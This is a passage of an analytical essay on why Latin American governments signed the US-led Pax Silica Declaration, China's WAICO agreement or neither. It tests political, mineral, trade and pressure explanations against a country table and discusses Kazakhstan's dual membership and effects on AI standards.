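Qi and Yin contrast the letter with China's offer to developing countries, which they describe as 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. That is a smaller offer than the 5,000 research projects mentioned in an earlier account of Xi's July speech.

China's criticism has one weak point for governments considering its technology, because Reuters also reported that Beijing was weighing restrictions on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. The United States had already restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. A country that picks either supplier could later lose access to that supplier's best systems, which is a practical reason to keep both suppliers or to download open models while they are available.

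### Whether a country can belong to both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June and the WAICO agreement less than three weeks later. The United States had welcomed Kazakhstan as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica and a source of critical minerals. Reuters reported that the WAICO signing set off "alarm bells" in Washington.

A country can therefore be a signatory to both initiatives, at least for a time. No one has announced that Washington removed Kazakhstan or that Kazakhstan left either initiative. The State Department described Paraguay as the 26th signatory, which is consistent with a list that still includes Kazakhstan, but Paraguay would also have been the 26th to sign if an earlier member had dropped out.

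It is less certain that a country can benefit from both. Pax Silica has produced few projects for any member, so it is hard to tell whether Washington is withholding them from Kazakhstan. WAICO was still in preparation in November. So far, dual membership has meant only that a country has signed both, and it will be tested when one side offers money or technology on condition that the country gives up something from the other.

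Kazakhstan also has more bargaining power than many countries. It is the world's largest uranium producer, has other minerals that American companies want, and borders both China and Russia, so Washington would lose a useful partner by expelling it. Chile and Brazil have comparable mineral wealth and might expect similar patience. El Salvador and Costa Rica would have less leverage, and they sell so little to China that a WAICO seat would hardly be worth a dispute with Washington.

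Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Some lists of members also include it in WAICO, but it was not among the eight governments that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July, and Reuters reported in August that Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both initiatives.

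Singapore could be WAICO's unidentified 38th signatory, but that seems unlikely. It should not count as a second example of dual membership unless Singapore or WAICO confirms that it signed. Wong and colleagues describe Singapore as courting both Chinese and American companies, but it can do that without joining WAICO.

In November, Singapore moved closer to the United States on technology controls. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on preventing the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The other nine signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

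All ten signatories of this smaller agreement belong to Pax Silica, but neither Kazakhstan nor any of the six Latin American members signed it. Kazakhstan's absence is weak evidence that it was being punished, because Germany and most other Pax Silica members did not sign either. If Washington makes the agreement a condition for access to its most sensitive technology, Pax Silica membership alone will not qualify the Latin American members.

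## How analysts explain the division, and how well the explanations fit

Analysts explain Latin America's choices by four main factors: the government's political leaning, the minerals and other assets a country can offer, its trade with China and the United States, and pressure or rewards from Washington. Political leaning best predicts which initiative a government joined. It fits eight of the nine signatories and partly fits Venezuela.

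None of the four does well at predicting which governments signed nothing. That is a serious gap, because about half the region signed nothing.

### A cold war or a swing region

The Rio Times, an English-language news outlet, followed both sets of signings. In *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China*, published on 26 June, Silva (2026) presented the new Latin American memberships as additions to an anti-China bloc and considered what they meant for investors. In *The Chip Enclosure*, published the same day, Vargas (2026) wrote that the chip industry was being deliberately fragmented and that each signature helped to wall China off. This is a plausible account of Washington's aims, but it doesn't explain why Chile would help to exclude China, its best customer.

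Petrov (2026), in *The New Cold War of Trade, Tech and Minerals*, put more weight on the region's own choices. Writing on 16 July, the day of the WAICO ceremony, he called Latin America a "critical swing region" that outside powers are pulling in different directions but that can resist them. The term fits Chile, where policy changed with the president, but it fits Cuba much less well because Washington would not have accepted Cuba as a trusted partner.

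Some Latin American critics see a conflict that Washington started. ALAI's *Pax Silica nueva estrategia de guerra* (2026), a February issue of a left-wing magazine edited in Mexico, calls the initiative a "new strategy of war" in its title. The issue appeared four months before any country in the region joined.

Beijing says developing countries wanted a forum of their own, which matches the reasons Brazil gave for signing. But Argentina and El Salvador, which also belong to the Global South, joined Pax Silica. Le Grand Continent's *Con la puesta en marcha de la Organización Mundial de Cooperación* (2026) reports that Beijing hopes to expand WAICO to 40 or even 50 members.

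Le Grand Continent also observes that WAICO appeals particularly to participants in China's Belt and Road Initiative. That pattern does not hold in Latin America. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had all joined the Belt and Road by 2022 but signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Brazil never joined the Belt and Road but signed the WAICO agreement. BRICS membership is not a reliable guide either, because India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica.

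Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that countries manage their dependencies across the whole range of AI technology, from critical minerals to legal norms, rather than taking sides. Brazil, for example, uses American cloud services and Chinese network equipment, and its AI bill resembles European law. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) similarly warns that a focus on the US-China rivalry hides the AI strategies that Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa are developing on their own. Both arguments describe what governments do day to day better than they explain why a government signed one text and not the other.

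### The case for digital non-alignment

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, proposed a third course in Americas Quarterly in 2025, before either initiative had members. He compared the AI plans that Washington and Beijing had published that July. The American plan's goal was technological dominance, while the Chinese plan described AI as a global public good. He thought Latin American countries would risk decades of dependence if they adopted either model wholesale.

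His precedent was the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members dealt with both Cold War blocs without joining either. For AI, he proposed common technical standards that would let a customer change suppliers, and joint procurement rules that would make it harder for an outside power to push one government into an exclusive deal. Countries could also share costs through a research consortium, with Brazil as its anchor. Mexico would contribute manufacturing, Argentina research institutions and Chile digital infrastructure.

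Of those four countries, Argentina and Chile were in Pax Silica a year later, Brazil had signed the WAICO agreement and Mexico had done neither. Levy Yeyati had suggested that the Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, might develop shared rules. Chile is the bloc's only member in Pax Silica. Mercosur is even more divided, with Argentina and Paraguay in Pax Silica, Brazil in WAICO and Uruguay outside both.

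Neither text prevents these countries from buying computing power together or agreeing on standards. The obstacle is that each government has been negotiating alone, which Levy Yeyati advised against. Writing from Chile, Salazar Onfray (2026) argues in *La inteligencia artificial desde el Sur Global* that the region could improve global AI rules with its experience of public health systems, social protection and digital government, but that its voice will stay fragmented without more cooperation.

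*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* describes a first step, the regional plan that about 20 countries adopted in Santo Domingo. Common rules cost less than joint purchasing, though, and the plan does not commit any country to a shared budget. Celso Amorim, Lula's foreign policy adviser, considers Europe and Latin America natural allies on regulation, governance and AI ethics, according to The Star. Europe could help Latin American governments write laws, but they would still have to get most of their advanced technology from American or Chinese companies.

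### Testing the four explanations

An explanation that fits every outcome explains nothing, so each needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. The table uses these rules:

- **Political leaning:** right-wing governments join Pax Silica and left-wing governments join WAICO.
- **Minerals and other assets:** countries with something substantial to add to the AI supply chain join Pax Silica. The others join WAICO or stay out.
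- **Trade dependence:** a country joins the initiative of whichever power is the larger customer for its exports.
- **US pressure or reward:** governments that receive benefits from Washington, or give in to its pressure, join Pax Silica. Governments that Washington punishes join WAICO, and those it mostly leaves alone stay out.

"Fits" means the rule predicts what the country did. The table covers the nine countries that signed in June and July, Paraguay, and five of the countries that signed neither text.

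| Country | Political leaning | Minerals and other assets | Trade dependence | US pressure or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pax Silica** | | | | |
| Argentina | Fits: Milei is on the right | Fits: lithium | Unclear: about a tenth of exports to each power | Fits: $20 billion swap line |
| Chile | Fits: Kast is on the right | Fits: copper and lithium | Fails: China buys over twice as much as the US | Fits: visa restrictions, then tariff talks |
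| Costa Rica | Fits: right-wing government | Fits: chip engineers | Fits: almost half of exports to the US, 2% to China | Fits: chip partnership and visa pressure |
| El Salvador | Fits: Bukele is on the right | Fails: no advanced chips, few critical minerals | Fits: a third of exports to the US, almost none to China | Fits: trade agreement |
| Panama | Fits: Mulino is on the right | Fits: canal and ports | Fits: most canal cargo is US trade | Fits: threats over the canal, chip partnership |
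| Paraguay (October) | Fits: Peña is on the right | Fits: hydropower | Unclear: sells little to either | Unclear: no specific reward announced |
| **WAICO** | | | | |
| Brazil | Fits: Lula is on the left | Fails: second-largest rare earth reserves | Fits: 29% of exports to China, 11% to the US | Partly: tariffs, but AI ties with China came first |
| Cuba | Fits: communist government | Fails: nickel and cobalt | Fits: sells the US almost nothing | Fits: sanctions and oil blockade |
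| Nicaragua | Fits: Ortega and Murillo are on the left | Fits: no chips, no significant lithium or copper | Fails: the US is by far the largest customer | Fits: sanctions and a planned tariff |
| Venezuela | Partly: left-wing ruling party, but recognition from Trump | Partly: gas and bauxite, but no chip industry | Fails: Washington had controlled oil sales since early 2026 | Fails: signed despite US pressure to cut ties with China |
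| **Neither** | | | | |
| Mexico | Fails: Sheinbaum is on the left | Fails: a main supplier of AI servers to the US | Fails: over 80% of exports to the US | Fails: minerals agreement with Washington |
| Colombia | Fails: Petro was on the left | Unclear: no obvious main contribution | Fails: 30% of exports to the US, 5% to China | Fails: US sanctions on Petro |
| Peru | Unclear: between governments | Fails: copper | Fails: over a third of exports to China | Fails: minerals agreement with Washington |
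| Uruguay | Fails: centre-left government | Unclear: clean electricity, but few minerals | Fails: a quarter of exports to China, a tenth to the US | Fits: little of either |
| Ecuador | Fails: Noboa is on the right | Fails: copper | Unclear: close trade ties with both | Fails: minerals agreement with Washington |

Political leaning fits eight of the nine original signatories, US pressure or reward fits seven, and minerals and trade each fit five. Of the five countries in the table that signed neither text, only Uruguay fits any explanation, and it fits only US pressure or reward.

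The counts are a rough guide because several cells depend on judgement, nine countries are a small sample, and the explanations overlap. Argentina, for example, has a right-wing president in Milei, received a large American rescue, and has lithium, so its case cannot show which of the three mattered most. The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes.

### Political leaning and the change of government in Chile

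Chile comes closest to a natural experiment because its president changed between February and June 2026, while its mines, customers and dependence on China hardly did. Under Gabriel Boric, relations with the United States had deteriorated to the point of US visa restrictions. José Antonio Kast's government signed the Declaration within four months of taking office. Trade and copper therefore cannot explain the shift.

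Washington also moved from punishing officials to negotiating. But it negotiated with a government that already wanted closer relations, so the election still seems the more basic cause.

Political leaning is a weaker explanation outside Latin America. Britain, Australia and South Korea all had centre-left governments when they signed the Declaration at the December 2025 launch. Their alliances with the United States are decades old and have survived many changes of party. In much of Latin America, however, parties disagree about the relationship with Washington, so whether a government is on the left or right better predicts its foreign policy.

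In Venezuela, ideology and closeness to Washington predict different choices. Delcy Rodríguez's left-wing party had long worked with China, which would predict joining WAICO, but she depended on Washington's goodwill, which would predict caution. The older relationship with Beijing seems to have mattered more, although signing also had few downsides for her.

The explanation fits governments that stayed out much less well. Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay had left-wing or centre-left presidents but did not sign the WAICO agreement. Ecuador has not joined Pax Silica, although its president, Daniel Noboa, is close to Trump. No clear case in the region contradicts a weaker version of the rule, that left-wing governments avoid Pax Silica and right-wing ones avoid WAICO. But this version is easy to satisfy, because any government that joins neither group fits it.

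### Minerals bring offers from both powers

Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a data graphic with a short commentary, says that some choices reflect old alliances and others "what lies underground". It contrasts Chile, which has copper and lithium and joined Pax Silica, with Indonesia, which dominates nickel and joined WAICO. But minerals cannot have decided the choice, since both countries have large mineral industries and they joined opposite initiatives.

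Brazil and Peru present the same difficulty. Brazil has rare earths and joined WAICO, while Peru has copper and joined neither initiative.

Broadening the explanation from minerals to "assets" makes it fit more countries but harder to test. Costa Rica fits because of its engineers and Panama because of its canal. El Salvador could fit too if permissive laws count as an asset. But by that standard, Uruguay should also have joined Pax Silica, because it has clean electricity and software companies.

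Minerals better explain why Washington and Beijing want these countries and how hard the countries can bargain. In *Five ways AI impacts geopolitical risk in Latin America*, the political risk analyst James Bosworth (who writes as boz) argues that mineral and energy wealth gives the region leverage, and that governments should demand technology transfer in return. Chile's lower house made that demand in October. Brazil has gone further by insisting that its minerals be refined at home, and has done so without joining Pax Silica. A country with valuable minerals can therefore use them to get better terms as a member or to stay outside.

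Levinson thinks both powers may be making unwise bets on Latin America, because the economic return is likely to be small and the promised rare earths may never materialise or may matter little by the time they do. His scepticism about timing is reasonable, since mines take years to open. It fits Argentina, where much of the promised copper has yet to be mined, better than Chile, which already supplies a large share of the world's copper and lithium.

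### Trade limits what governments do after signing

Francisco Urdinez, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, makes the most developed economic argument. In *The New Cold War and the Future of China–US Rivalry in LAC*, the final chapter of his book on the subject, Urdinez (2025) examines the consequences of China's economic displacement of the United States in the region. In the China Focus interview *How China Displaced the United States in Latin America*, he points not only to trade but also to Washington's retreat from investment and development finance over two decades. He argues that China's growing role has changed governments' policies, public opinion and votes in international institutions. Dialogue Earth likewise describes a commercial shift that has become political and strategic.

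China's economic weight does not reliably turn into diplomatic support. If it did, Chile should have been among the first to join WAICO, and Peru would probably have joined too. Nicaragua signed in Shanghai even though it sells far more to the United States than to China.

These cases show that current export shares are a poor guide to who signed what. They do not refute Urdinez's argument, which concerns gradual change across the region and also allows for ideology, so it does not predict what one government will do at one summit.

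The trade explanation fits better in a weaker form, in which governments only avoid joining an initiative that might offend their larger customer. Mexico and Colombia, which sell mainly to the United States, stayed out of WAICO, and Peru and Uruguay, which sell more to China, stayed out of Pax Silica. Chile, Nicaragua and Venezuela are still exceptions. But as with political leaning, any country that joined neither initiative fits automatically.

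Trade explains more about what governments did after signing. Kast, Milei and Lula all signed without cutting major commercial ties to the other power. An election can change within months which declaration a government signs, but exporters cannot replace a customer that quickly, and they put pressure on presidents of every party.

### Pressure and rewards from Washington

Critics on the left explain the division mainly by American coercion. Revista Opera's *A geopolítica da IA e o projeto de dominação dos EUA* (2026) argues that the United States answers every attempt at technological autonomy with tariffs and threats, and that Brazil needs public AI infrastructure to escape "digital colonization". Modern Diplomacy uses the term "digital mercantilism" for an American policy that treats chips and data centres as strategic assets and uses access to them to pressure other countries.

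Washington certainly used pressure, but the results varied by country. Panama left the Belt and Road and later joined Pax Silica, while Brazil deepened its AI cooperation with China. Analysts who argue that coercion can produce either result need to specify in advance when it will work and when it will backfire.

A government's other options may partly explain its choice. Panama depends on American shipping, whereas Brazil has a large market, a diversified economy and a customer in China for much of what it exports. That does not explain Colombia, where Washington sanctioned President Gustavo Petro himself and he did not turn to WAICO. Venezuela is even harder to explain. Washington used more force there than in any other country, and the government joined WAICO anyway. Urdinez warns in the China Focus interview that a security-driven policy, particularly in cases such as Venezuela, may make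 up for lost economic influence in the short term but damage American credibility. Venezuela's signature in Shanghai is consistent with his warning, although it is a single gesture that required little of the government.

Rewards also explain only some countries' choices. Of the five Latin American countries that reached minerals agreements with Washington in February, only Argentina and Paraguay have joined Pax Silica. Chile, which was not among the five, joined in June.

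The rewards within Pax Silica are small. IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported $50 million in foreign assistance from the June summit. The US swap line for Argentina was 400 times as large. If American money influenced Milei, it was probably the rescue of the peso rather than anything Pax Silica offered.

These weak rewards are central to an American policy debate. In *The Battle for Latin America's AI Future* (Americas Quarterly, 2026), Brian Fonseca and Alexandra Bishop recommend "strategic displacement" of Chinese technology in the region. They argue that the United States must provide credible alternatives if it wants governments to give that technology up. Francisco Bencosme told a US congressional commission in March that Washington should not try to constrain the region's choices (*Francisco Bencosme Testimony*, 2026). He recommended sustained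 funding from Congress and a dedicated White House mechanism to keep policy consistent.

The two positions overlap on money but differ on the goal. Fonseca and Bishop see a good alternative as a way to remove Chinese suppliers. Bencosme thinks the United States succeeds if the region can choose freely, even if some countries choose Chinese equipment. The State Department's draft letter is much closer to Fonseca and Bishop's goal, but in it the department asks governments to choose without adding an alternative. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) describes the letter as unsent.

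Price makes it difficult to offer credible alternatives to Chinese AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese AI could become the default in much of the Global South. Its main example was DeepSeek's app, which became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil, in the weeks after its release. This happened more than a year before WAICO had any members, so users adopted the app without a treaty. A government's decision to sign the Pax Silica Declaration does not by itself give them a reason to stop using it.

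An American alternative would therefore have to compete on cost, financing and reliability as well as quality. The June suspension of Anthropic's leading models made it harder for Washington to argue that American AI is reliable. American companies would also have to make proposals as specific as the Huawei and iFlytek project in Brazil.

### Whether Latin America has "split"

The word is accurate in one respect. No Latin American government is known to have signed both texts, and those that signed one divided fairly neatly along political lines. They could have signed both, as Kazakhstan did.

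"Split" is a misleading description of the whole region. Nine of its twenty countries had signed one of the two texts by the end of July, and IANS reported in October that Paraguay had become the tenth. The other ten are not known to have signed either. They include Colombia, Peru and Mexico, the region's second-largest economy. The division looks larger by population, because a little over half of Latin Americans live in the ten signatory countries, but much of that total comes from Brazil, which has about a third of the region's people.

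Global counts can also exaggerate the division. Voronoi wrote in late August that roughly ninety countries had "picked a camp". At that time, Pax Silica had some 25 signatories and at least 37 countries had signed the WAICO agreement, about sixty in total. Adding the governments that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement brings the total to only about seventy. The commentary also puts Vietnam on the sidelines, although Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July. But it rightly adds that the map is "not a simple binary".

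The Pax Silica text is also a political declaration, while the World AI Cooperation Organization's is a treaty that awaits ratification. Neither requires a country to give up a supplier, a customer or membership of the other group. *Pax Silica: alliances, frontier and markets in the geopolitics of the chip*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, advises reading the American initiative mainly as a signal. According to the paper, Pax Silica introduces no new semiconductor policies and presents existing arrangements, including a mining agreement with Argentina, in grander terms.

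Governments can easily reverse these choices by staying away from Pax Silica meetings or not ratifying the WAICO agreement. Argentina dropped its plan to join BRICS within weeks of Milei taking office. A division that follows party politics will probably shift as voters change governments.

### How a weak text can still have effects

The best reply to this scepticism is that even non-binding signatures can influence investment and technical standards, and those effects could outlast the politicians who signed.

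A company choosing between two similar sites for a data centre may need American export licences for its chips and a loan from a US government lender, and it has to guess whether relations with Washington will remain good for the life of the building. The host country's membership of Pax Silica could count in a site's favour on each point. Once the company has built there, nearby suppliers and power companies also have a reason to invest, and a later government would find the project much harder to undo than the declaration.

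Intel's decision to move work from Costa Rica to Vietnam suggests, however, that membership is only one consideration, and perhaps a minor one. None of the ten Latin American signatories has yet received a large investment that clearly resulted from signing.

The argument about standards is stronger. If Panama's planned cargo scheme works, ports will buy software that reads its digital records, customs officers will train on it, and exporters will adapt their paperwork. Each new user makes the format more useful to others and a rival format more expensive to introduce. WAICO's standards could have the same effect.

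Pax Silica has an advantage here because of its participants. Le Grand Continent points out that the Netherlands has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Britain is important in chip design. Taiwan, which makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, attended the June summit without signing. China is the only WAICO member with a comparable position. Rules that the hardware producers agree on would affect Brazil and Mexico through the products those countries buy, even if neither signed anything.

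Signing might at least give a country a say in such rules, but the Latin American members have had little say so far. None of them signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. If those groups set the rules on who can buy advanced chips, Chile and Argentina may have to follow rules they did not help write.
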